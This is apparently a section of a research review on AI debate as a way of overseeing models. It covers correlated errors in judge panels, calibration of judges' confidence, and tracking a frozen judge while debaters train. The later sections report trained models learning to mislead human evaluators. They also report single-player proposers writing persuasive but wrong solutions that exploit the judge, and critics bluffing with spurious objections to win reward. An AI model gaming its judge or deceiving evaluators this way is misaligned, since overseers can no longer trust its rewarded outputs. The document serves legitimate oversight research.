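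*SLMJury* shows how little a panel can gain when its judges' errors are correlated. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's solution, and said whether the solution was correct, 64,824 times in all. The researchers then tested all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, deciding by majority vote. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is half the study's standard error. The worst panel was right 88.82% of the time.

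If the members of the best panel had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time, and at least two members would have been wrong together on about 3.2% of the cases. The observed figure was 10.4%. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the difference. A program decided which solutions were correct by comparing final answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may misclassify a few. Any careful judge would be marked wrong on those same cases.

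The researchers explain the small gain with a formula for the variance of a panel's error. For *K* judges with error rate ε and average pairwise error correlation ρ, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

The term in brackets is the same correction that reduces the value of several verdicts on one question. If ρ is 0.3, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones and seven are worth 2.5. Adding more judges can never make the panel worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3 independent judges. The researchers suggest that panels with less correlated errors might do better, but choosing them requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong. An experimenter with known answers can see this, though the choice may not carry over to new kinds of question.

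*SLMJury* reports panel accuracy and results by question type. The five dimensions it studies don't include calibration, and swap consistency doesn't apply to its correctness verdicts because each verdict is about a single solution.

### The case for juries in debate

Correlation between judges' errors matters more in debate training than an average over questions suggests, because debaters in training look for whatever wins. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that a jury could reduce the danger of debaters learning to exploit a judge's systematic errors, but only if the jurors' errors are weakly correlated. If all the jurors share a bias, enlarging the jury does not remove it.

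Even when jurors err independently, their majority vote is unreliable on questions that mislead most of them, such as the hardest detective story. If each of seven jurors independently has a 60% chance of erring, the majority is wrong 71% of the time. A dishonest debater gains by steering towards such questions, so the honest side depends on misleading claims being rare, including those that debaters can find only by searching. Average panel accuracy doesn't measure how rare these claims are.

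Diverse jurors help because a claim that fools one juror is less likely to fool the rest. Carro and colleagues, who tested several kinds of panel, identify four questions that Voudouris and colleagues leave unanswered: whether to weight votes by confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with models.

### Votes by people and by models

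Carro and colleagues sorted existing human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took majority votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028 after correction). Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, or two more correct groups.

Voting probably contributed little to the gain of 19.4 points. Of the 216 judges in the groups, 19.9% moved from a wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% moved the other way, so individual accuracy rose 13 points before any votes were combined. In a largely overlapping pool of judges, individual accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, about one point below the groups' accuracy. If the judges in the groups were about as accurate as that pool, they began near 48%. A majority vote tends to lower accuracy that is below 50% and raise accuracy that is above it, so the rise looks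 larger in the group votes than in the individual answers. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would have raised 61.3% to about 67%. The groups scored lower than that, but with only 72 groups the shortfall could be chance.

The model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some prompted with the correct general belief and some with a mistaken one. Either group could be the majority, always by one judge. Panels of three voted for the right answer 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Panels of seven did so 52.5% of the time before and 56.3% after. Neither gain was significant. Panels of three with a mistaken majority were right 12% of the time both before and after the debate.

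The individual accuracies explain why these panels did so badly. After a debate, single Claude judges who held the correct belief were right 93% of the time, and those who held the mistaken one were right 8% of the time. If a judge's chance of being right depends only on its belief, the errors of two judges who share a belief have a correlation of about 0.73, and three such judges are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. Carro and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04 or less) between single judges' verdicts on the same topic, probably because each topic had as many judges with the correct belief as with the mistaken one. An experimenter who grouped the verdicts only by topic would therefore have missed the correlation among judges who share a belief.

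### When the judges confer

Discussion lets judges correct one another's errors, but it can also spread them. Carro and colleagues had panels of models hold three rounds of discussion after the debate. In uniform panels, where every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view. Minority judges who held the right answer switched more often than those who held the wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% versus 8.6% in panels of seven).

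This would be worrying for debate, which depends on the truth being easier to defend. But the gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers offer another explanation, that judges prompted with the mistaken belief may hold to it more firmly. The gap reversed in diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each judge a different persona. There, minority judges with the wrong answer gave way more often than those with the right one (25.8% against 18.7% with three judges, and 27.8% against 11.1% with seven).

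Requiring uniform panels of three to reach a consensus significantly lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which counted panels that never agreed as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, while only 24 went from a right majority to a wrong result. *SLMJury* also found that discussion among judges lowered accuracy in every configuration it tried. Its best discussing panel scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the same model judging alone. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of correct or incorrect gives judges little to examine, so a confident mistake can spread.

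People's accuracy hardly changed when they conferred, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while the accuracy of diverse panels of seven models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so the study can't show which caused the difference. The study also didn't include diverse panels that voted without discussion, which would most directly test whether a jury with weakly correlated errors is harder to fool.

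## Checking the judge's stated confidence

Weighting votes by confidence, as Carro and colleagues did with some of their panels, improves a panel only if confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones. Developers also rely on confidence tracking accuracy when they discard hesitant verdicts before training, or when they reward a debater with the probability the judge gave to the debater's answer instead of a win or loss. A calibrated judge is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

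### Three measures on twenty verdicts

Suppose a judge picks one of two answers to each of twenty questions and states its confidence in each pick:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |

A calibration curve plots the share of correct verdicts against stated confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's points at 80% and 90% confidence lie below it, so the judge is overconfident at those levels.

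Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row counting in proportion to its number of verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{20}(0) + \tfrac{10}{20}(0.10) + \tfrac{5}{20}(0.10) = 0.075$$

Judges state many different confidence levels, so researchers usually group the judgments into bins ten percentage points wide and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were right.

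The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 80% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.04 and a wrong one adds 0.64. For the twenty verdicts,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{3(0.16)+2(0.36)+7(0.04)+3(0.64)+4(0.01)+1(0.81)}{20} \approx 0.21$$

A judge who always stated 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. If the judge in this example kept its verdicts but corrected its confidence to 60%, 70% and 80%, its score would improve only slightly, from 0.2125 to 0.205. A Brier score usually depends mostly on how well the judge can tell right from wrong, so a lower score is not in itself evidence of better calibration.

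### A lean that pooling hides

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects proposed answers and always states 80% confidence. It accepts 100 answers, and 70 of those verdicts are correct. It rejects another 100, and 90 of those verdicts are correct. Overall, 160 of its 200 verdicts are correct, which is 80%, so its ECE is zero. But its stated confidence is 10 points too high when it accepts and 10 points too low when it rejects.

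Among the 200 answers, the judge rejected 10 of the 80 correct ones and accepted 30 of the 120 wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 12.5% and its false acceptance rate is 25%. If 70% of the answers had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, 89% of its acceptances and 72% of its rejections would have been right. The judge would then have seemed too cautious about accepting. An experimenter should therefore report calibration separately for acceptances and rejections, along with the base rate.

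Something similar happened with people in the main debate experiment of Carro and colleagues, who rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| People's general belief before the debate | People | Right after the debate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 70% | 66 |
| Mistaken | 45 | 44% | 70 |
| Both | 92 | 58% | 68 |

Taken together, these people look about 10 points overconfident, but those with the correct belief were 4 points underconfident and those with the mistaken one were 25 points overconfident. These gaps are rough because 0 on the scale meant "not at all confident", so somebody guessing between two statements might reasonably answer 10 yet be right half the time. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, and the group that was wrong more often was slightly more confident.

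### A calibrated judge who is always wrong about B

A judge can be perfectly calibrated even when its errors depend entirely on which answer is true. Suppose a judge sees no arguments or evidence and knows only that A is the right answer to 70% of questions. It picks A every time, states 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time. It is still calibrated if we split its verdicts by which answer it picked, because it never picks B. But it is always wrong when B is true and never wrong when A is true.

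Both facts can hold because calibration and error rates group the cases differently. Calibration depends on the fraction of verdicts at a given confidence that are right, while an error rate is the fraction of cases with a given true answer that the judge gets wrong. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates has the same combination, since it updates correctly but errs only when the true answer is "yes".

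Unequal error rates alone therefore don't prove that a judge reasons badly. A better test is to use a set in which A and B are correct equally often, tell the judge so, and see whether it still favors one of them. If it always picks A with 70% confidence, it will be right half the time, so its confidence will be 20 points too high.

Whether the lean is rational makes little difference for training, because a debater assigned to defend B loses to this judge however good its case is, and *J* is zero. Checking calibration therefore doesn't replace splitting error rates by the correct answer.

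### Why confident errors do more damage

If a model judge gives the wrong verdict on 55% of runs for one debate and 95% of runs for another, a majority vote over five runs will be wrong 59% of the time for the first debate and 99.9% of the time for the second. Repeating the judgment therefore corrects many of the errors that vary between runs, but almost none of those the judge makes consistently.

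Filtering by confidence has the same weakness. A 75% cut-off removes an error the judge made at 60% confidence and keeps one it made at 95%. Fewer errors then reach training, but they are the ones the judge is least likely to correct.

Confident errors by the judge also give the liar a larger reward when the reward depends on the judge's confidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. If the judge wrongly favours the false answer at 55%, the liar scores 0.29 more than the honest debater. At 95%, the difference is 4.25.

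### What people's confidence was worth

Four studies allow a comparison between all the verdicts that people gave and the ones they were most confident about.

| Study and setting | Confident verdicts | All verdicts right | Confident verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debates read without interaction | 75% or more | 88% | 94% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debates | 95% or more | 84% | 88% |
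| Carro and colleagues, people after a debate | 85 or more out of 100 | 61% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | 6 or 7 out of 7 | about 52% | below 50% |

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study stated their confidence most reliably. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75% retained 65% of them. By subtraction, the discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time, although their stated confidence was below 75%. This fits the paper's finding that judges in debates were underconfident. Part of this underconfidence may come from the scale, since judges could not state more than 95%. The retained verdicts still contained about a third of all the errors. Debates without interaction supplied only some of the study's 953 verdicts.

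Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every cut-off. Debate also had lower Brier scores, which the paper interprets as better calibration, but some of that difference must come from accuracy. People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. If they had always stated those percentages as their confidence, they would have been perfectly calibrated in both cases, but their Brier scores would have been 0.11 with debate and 0.17 with consultancy.

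The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had more reason to state their real beliefs. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 each time they continued for another round. A judge gets the best average score under this kind of rule by reporting what it believes. But the researchers paid the judges by the hour and used the scores only to rank them. The penalty for mild overconfidence was also small. A judge who states 95% and is right 88% of the time loses about 0.055 points per verdict compared with stating 88%, roughly the same as the penalty for one more round.

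In the 154 human debates, judges were right 88% of the time when they stated 95% confidence or more, so they erred more than twice as often as their confidence implied. Wrong labels may explain much of this gap. Correcting for 7.5% wrong labels would raise the measured 88% to a true accuracy of about 95%. But the correction probably overstates accuracy even more here than it does across all verdicts, because confident verdicts probably involve fewer ambiguous questions.

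Some of the errors look like overconfidence. In 25% of them, the judge ended the debate after a single round, and in another 8% it stopped immediately after changing sides. Either way, the honest debater had no chance to reply to the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

The study also reports ECE for the final verdicts:

| Setting | Sessions | ECE | Judge's average score |
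|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 0.11 | -0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 0.17 | -1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 0.16 | -1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 0.17 | -1.16 |

Chance accounts for part of each ECE, because the share of right verdicts in a small bin rarely equals the judge's true accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated judge spread its verdicts evenly over five bins and got 80% of them right, its ECE would still average about 0.06 with 154 verdicts and 0.07 with 96. The advantage of human debate over consultancy is larger than the difference between these two averages, but every group's raw ECE makes its calibration look worse than it was.

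Judges in three of the four settings scored below -1, the score for stating 50% at the start and stopping immediately. The charge for continuing can't fully explain these low scores. Human consultancies averaged four rounds, so the charge came to about 0.2 at most, which leaves -1.04. These judges were right 74% of the time, and if they had always stated 74%, they would have averaged -0.83 before the charge. The gap between -0.83 and -1.04 came from confidence that didn't match accuracy, particularly from confident errors.

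Calibration curves gave similar results. To get enough data, the researchers used the probabilities from every turn, which makes the points less independent. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. GPT-4 debates had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), apparently because judges often stayed between 50% and 60%. A judge who learns nothing from a debate can still be well calibrated by staying near 50%.

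The study also splits its consultancies by honesty, sorts errors by cause, and compares the variance of verdicts within questions, which is a rough substitute for agreement among judges. It doesn't measure swap consistency.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, people's verdicts were 61.3% accurate before filtering. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%. A cut-off of 85 raised it to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. These percentages fit a pool of 217 people, with 60 remaining at the higher cut-off and 45 of them right. If these counts are correct, the 95% interval for accuracy at that cut-off is about 63% to 84%. Even 75% is low for people who rated their confidence at 85 or more.

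People's confidence also sometimes rose when their accuracy didn't. After a consultancy, the average confidence of 80 people rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. In the group discussions that followed some debates, confidence rose from 66 to 71 while accuracy stayed at about 62%. Debate raised both confidence and accuracy. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that debate improved people's accuracy and the calibration of their confidence.

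The detective-story experiment is the least encouraging. Of the 369 people, 107 rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between confidence and accuracy. In the 297 debates where one side used a planted rhetorical trick, the odds of agreeing with that side rose by 19% with each additional point of confidence (95% interval 0% to 42%, p = 0.048). If someone with a confidence of 1 had a 50% chance of following the trick, someone with a confidence of 7 would have a 74% chance.

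That link is weak evidence, because it comes from one of many secondary analyses and would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also doesn't show that the tricks made people confident, since confident readers may be easier to sway. Still, keeping only the most confident verdicts would not have protected this panel. The study can't measure calibration, because a confidence rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a specific probability. It reports accuracy by story and by speaking order, but not swap consistency for individual debates or agreement among judges.

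### Models that are equally sure when wrong

A judge's stated confidence can carry little information about whether its verdict is right. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a correct or mistaken general belief in their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 82 with the correct belief, when it was nearly always right, and 80 with the mistaken one, when it was nearly always wrong (198 verdicts each). Without any assigned belief, the same model was right 79% of the time at an average confidence of 85, which looks like mild overconfidence and would not lead a reader to expect nearly every verdict to be wrong under a mistaken belief.

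With the mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence fell from 94% to 88% during the debate, while its accuracy rose to 20%. Both changes were improvements, but the judge was still wrong four times out of five at 88% average confidence, so no reasonable confidence cut-off would screen out its errors.

Confidence fell during the debate in every model and belief group, including groups whose accuracy improved. So a drop in a model's confidence doesn't mean its judgments got worse, and a developer who filtered on confidence after the debate might discard more verdicts from judges that the debate had helped.

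Stated confidence was also a weak predictor of whether a judge would keep its answer. In discussions among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who changed their answer had reported an average confidence of 77.8, compared with 80.8 for those who kept it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but too small to identify which judges would change their answer.

### Three ways to get a number from a judge

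A human judge's confidence can only be measured by asking. A scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" can't be compared directly with accuracy, so a percentage is better. For a two-option question, the simplest scale runs from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also showed judges a bar graph of the score they would receive if each answer were correct, so they could see how much overconfidence might lower their score before they committed.

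With a model judge, the experimenter has three options:

- Ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This is cheap and works with any model, but the number is just more text that the model generates, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right.
- Read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer token, the unit of text that it outputs next. If it assigns 0.6 to "A" and 0.2 to "B", its confidence in A is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This requires access to the model's probabilities.
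- Run the judge many times with some randomness and count the votes. This works without access to the probabilities, but costs as many runs as there are votes.

Carro and colleagues used self-reported confidence for their proprietary judges. For the open-source ones, they used the log-odds of one statement over the other to measure how strongly each judge held its assigned belief. A log-odds of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%.

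The three methods can give very different numbers for the same debate. Suppose a judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict and picks A in 14 of 20 runs, a vote share of 70%. The reasoning in each run determines the verdict before the judge gives it, so the token probability of A is 99% in those 14 runs and 1% in the other six. When asked for its confidence, the judge states 90%.

Averaging the token probabilities over the runs brings them back into line with the vote share, because both estimate the same quantity. If *r* is a line of reasoning that the judge might write,

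$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

In the example, the average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. A single token probability gives *P*(*A* | *r*) for only one *r*, so it misses the variation in *r*. The margin of error on a 70% vote share is about 20 points either way with 20 runs and about 9 points with 100 runs.

A vote share measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, which may differ from how often the verdict is right. Judge 1, which errs at random on a fifth of verdicts, would have a vote share of about 80%, which matches the accuracy of a single verdict. Judge 2, which is always wrong on a fifth of questions, would have a vote share of 100% on every question but be right on only 80% of them. Detecting this 20-point gap requires an answer key.

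No method is known in advance to be reliable, so an experimenter can collect all three measures on the same labelled debates and compare their Brier scores. The experimenter can also correct the chosen measure afterwards. This involves recording, on half of the labelled cases, how often verdicts at each confidence level are right, separately for acceptances and rejections, and replacing the stated numbers with those shares. The experimenter then tests the correction on the other half.

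This adjustment would change the confidence of the judge who always stated 80% to 70% for acceptances and 90% for rejections. It would not change any verdict, because both numbers are above 50%. It also can't help when a judge is almost equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts. An experimenter who didn't know which belief each copy of Claude Sonnet 4 held could only lower every stated confidence of about 80% to about 51%, the accuracy of the two groups combined.

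## Measuring again as the debaters are trained

An experimenter who corrects a judge's confidence on labelled debates assumes that later debates will resemble the labelled ones. Training the debaters undermines this assumption because it reinforces whatever arguments win, which changes what the judge reads. As a result, the judge can make many more mistakes even if it hasn't changed.

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong solutions but 90% of wrong solutions in an authoritative style, and one wrong solution in a hundred has that style. The measured false acceptance rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 5.9%. But a wrong solution in the authoritative style earns a reward 18 times as often as an ordinary one, so training favours the style. The rate rises to 47.5% if half of the wrong solutions use it, and to 90% if all of them do.

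### Early evidence from trained models

People's error rates can rise in this way too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward function based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between AI answers. Evaluators then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false acceptance rate increased by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody intended to train a deceptive model, and a developer who saw only the evaluators' growing approval would have taken it for progress. The headline results separate errors by whether the output was correct and by type of task, but do not cover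 agreement among evaluators or calibration.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a more hopeful result the same year in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions against copies of themselves, and the judge saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful, with skill measured by a debater's win rate against other checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training).

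In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said debate was the only protocol with a significant trend in that direction. An earlier experiment had found that stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, but its judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half of the consultants defend wrong answers, such a judge must accept at least 80% of those answers and can be right at most 60% of the time. Arnesen and his co-authors used a judge trained to be calibrated, and debate still had an advantage. Their main measure was still overall accuracy, which can't show whether errors depend on which answer is true unless it is broken down by question type.

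### What to plot during training

An experimenter can follow a judge's errors through training as follows:

1. Freeze the judge, including its instructions, so that any change in its errors comes from what it reads.
2. Set aside questions with known answers, and never use them or their answers in training.
3. At regular intervals, have the current debaters argue those questions before the judge, and count the four cells of the table of verdicts.
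4. Plot the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and MCC against training steps, beside the average reward and the share of proposed solutions that are correct.

A reward that rises while accuracy falls is the clearest sign that the system is learning to exploit the judge, a form of what researchers call reward hacking. But the debaters may have learned to exploit the judge in either direction, and MCC, which combines the four cells into one correlation, can't show which. Suppose half of the proposed solutions are correct throughout training, and the proposer's reward is the share of solutions that the judge accepts:

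| Point in training | Proposer's reward | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Later, if the proposer exploits the judge | 0.85 | 75% | 5% | 0.28 |
| Later, if the critic exploits the judge | 0.15 | 5% | 75% | 0.28 |

The fall in MCC is the same in both cases, but the reward moves in opposite directions. If a study publishes MCC, the share of correct solutions π and the share of accepted solutions *q*, a reader can recover the two error rates:

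$$J = \text{MCC}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{\pi(1-\pi)}}, \qquad \text{FAR} = q - \pi J, \qquad \text{FRR} = 1 - q - (1-\pi)J$$

In the second row, *J* is 0.28 × √(0.1275/0.25), or 0.20. The false acceptance rate is therefore 0.85 − 0.10, or 75%, and the false rejection rate is 0.15 − 0.10, or 5%.

The false acceptance rate can rise even if the proposer hasn't learned to exploit the judge, because as the proposer improves, its remaining mistakes fall on harder problems, where a judge probably has more trouble catching them. To tell whether exploitation or harder problems caused the rise, the experimenter can compare two checkpoints on only the problems that both got wrong. This leaves fewer cases, so the hidden set has to be large. A proposer that solves 75% of 1,000 problems leaves 250 wrong solutions, and two checkpoints will share fewer than that.

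### Training a proposer with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked a frozen judge while training a model on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts.) The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The researchers knew the answers but used them only for measurement, and they held back half of the problems from training.

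In the single-player version, the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In the debate version, a critic writes a short critique before the judge decides. One model plays both proposer and critic and learns from both roles. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers also trained a proposer directly on the answer key as an upper reference point.

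| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Judge's MCC as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Not applicable |

In the single-player version, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak. With a critic, the reward rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was two points higher with the critic, which closed about 45% of the gap between single-player training and training on the answer key. The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

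The evidence pools only three single-player runs, four debate runs with different settings and one run with the answer key. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. They also trained debate at a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so some of the delay in the judge's decline may come from slower training. Running the single-player version at the lower learning rate would test this. Slower training can't easily explain the whole result, though, because accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and then held.

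One late solution from the single-player runs shows what the judge was letting through. Nine letters arrive during the day in numerical order, each on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The question is how many orders of typing are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch, so the order depended only on which of letters 1 to 7 were still in the pile, giving 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the others were finished. With *k* old letters in the pile there are *k* + 2 possibilities, so the right total is

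$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 448 + 256 = 704$$

The solution contained many assurances that the reasoning was sound. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it, although a critic could have exposed the error in one sentence.

The researchers also read samples of the transcripts and found that the single-player proposer had learned to write text that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

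Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had the counts for all four cells. According to their statistical appendix, they summed these counts over a moving window of steps before calculating MCC, but the published curves show MCC rather than the counts. The other curves still allow an inference about the single-player runs. If the judge accepts more than half of the solutions and more than half of the solutions are correct, reward can rise while accuracy and MCC fall only if the false acceptance rate rises. If that rate had stayed the same or fallen, both *J* and MCC would have risen. This holds only approximately because the reward also includes small penalties for bad formatting.

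The inference is weaker for debate, because a judge's MCC can stay stable while the judge becomes more suspicious, accepting fewer wrong solutions and rejecting more correct ones. The study reports MCC but not calibration, agreement or differences between kinds of problem, and swap consistency doesn't apply.

Testing on held-out questions without knowing their answers would not have revealed the problem. In the single-player version, reward rose almost as much on held-out problems as on training problems, whereas training on the answer key produced a much larger gap between the two. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the system exploited the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one, so a system can learn an exploit from a few problems and use it on others.

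### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A judge that always sides with the critic has a *J* of zero, like one that accepts everything.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Training went similarly at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

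The reward gives a critic no reason to be honest about correct solutions. A critic that agrees a solution is correct gets nothing if all eight verdicts favour the proposer, but it gets 0.25 if it raises a trivial objection that sways two of them. The researchers' standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same whether or not the prompt asked for honesty. Its objections to ambiguous wording sometimes earned part of the reward but rarely won a majority of verdicts. An experimenter who recorded only majority verdicts would miss the reward that honest proposers lost to these objections.

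The judge did reject some bluffs. In one debate the critic attacked a correct solution to a problem about logarithms, claiming it contradicted itself when the first term of a sequence was zero. The judge worked through that case, found the proposer had handled it properly, and accepted the solution.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Qwen model's starting point, since it could already solve most of the problems and the experimenters had restricted its reasoning to make the task harder.

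Accuracy can rise under such a harsh judge as long as *J* stays positive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that a false acceptance teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer.

### Weaker judges and instructed liars

The benefit of another round of debate may depend on the judge's ability. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared training with no critic, with a critique, and with a critique the proposer could reply to. The judge's MCC was most stable and the proposer most accurate with the reply, and both were worst with no critic. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a proposer nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a critique alone. In preliminary runs,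 the reply did not help the normal judge.

The weakened judge's MCC was lower than the normal judge's from the start, but with the reply it declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, a single measurement before training could rank two judges in the wrong order.

In debates before the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, sometimes by inventing quotations, and the proposer answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. The critique alone easily swayed the judge, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it also read the proposer's reply.

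The same study tested a proposer instructed to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training then overrode this, and the proposer's accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A judge's error rates against debaters told to mislead may therefore no longer apply once those debaters are trained. The researchers call their experiment a mild test, since a system that had learned to mislead during earlier training might not stop so easily.

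### Selecting the best of many arguments

Repeating a full training run for every change of protocol is expensive. Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, tested a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Its researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and recorded how likely the judge was to accept the solution after each exchange. Choosing the solution that the judge is most likely to accept out of *n* imitates the pressure of training, and a larger *n* imitates stronger pressure. The same method can select the critiques that hurt the proposer most. Sampling took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question, so the main experiments used only 28 questions on programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs.

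Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued, and a smaller Qwen model judged. On programming questions without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, as in single-player training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the proposer reply to the critique increased accuracy further on programming and logic puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing on average, which seems to conflict with the training results. In preliminary runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. One possible explanation is that selection works on each question separately, while training lets a proposer learn an exploit on one question and use it on all the others. A fixed critic may therefore hold up under selection but not under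 training. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method.

The effect also varied between questions, which the average did not show. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the critic could calculate a specific input on which the program failed. They hurt on a question where even the strongest critic could not find such an input.

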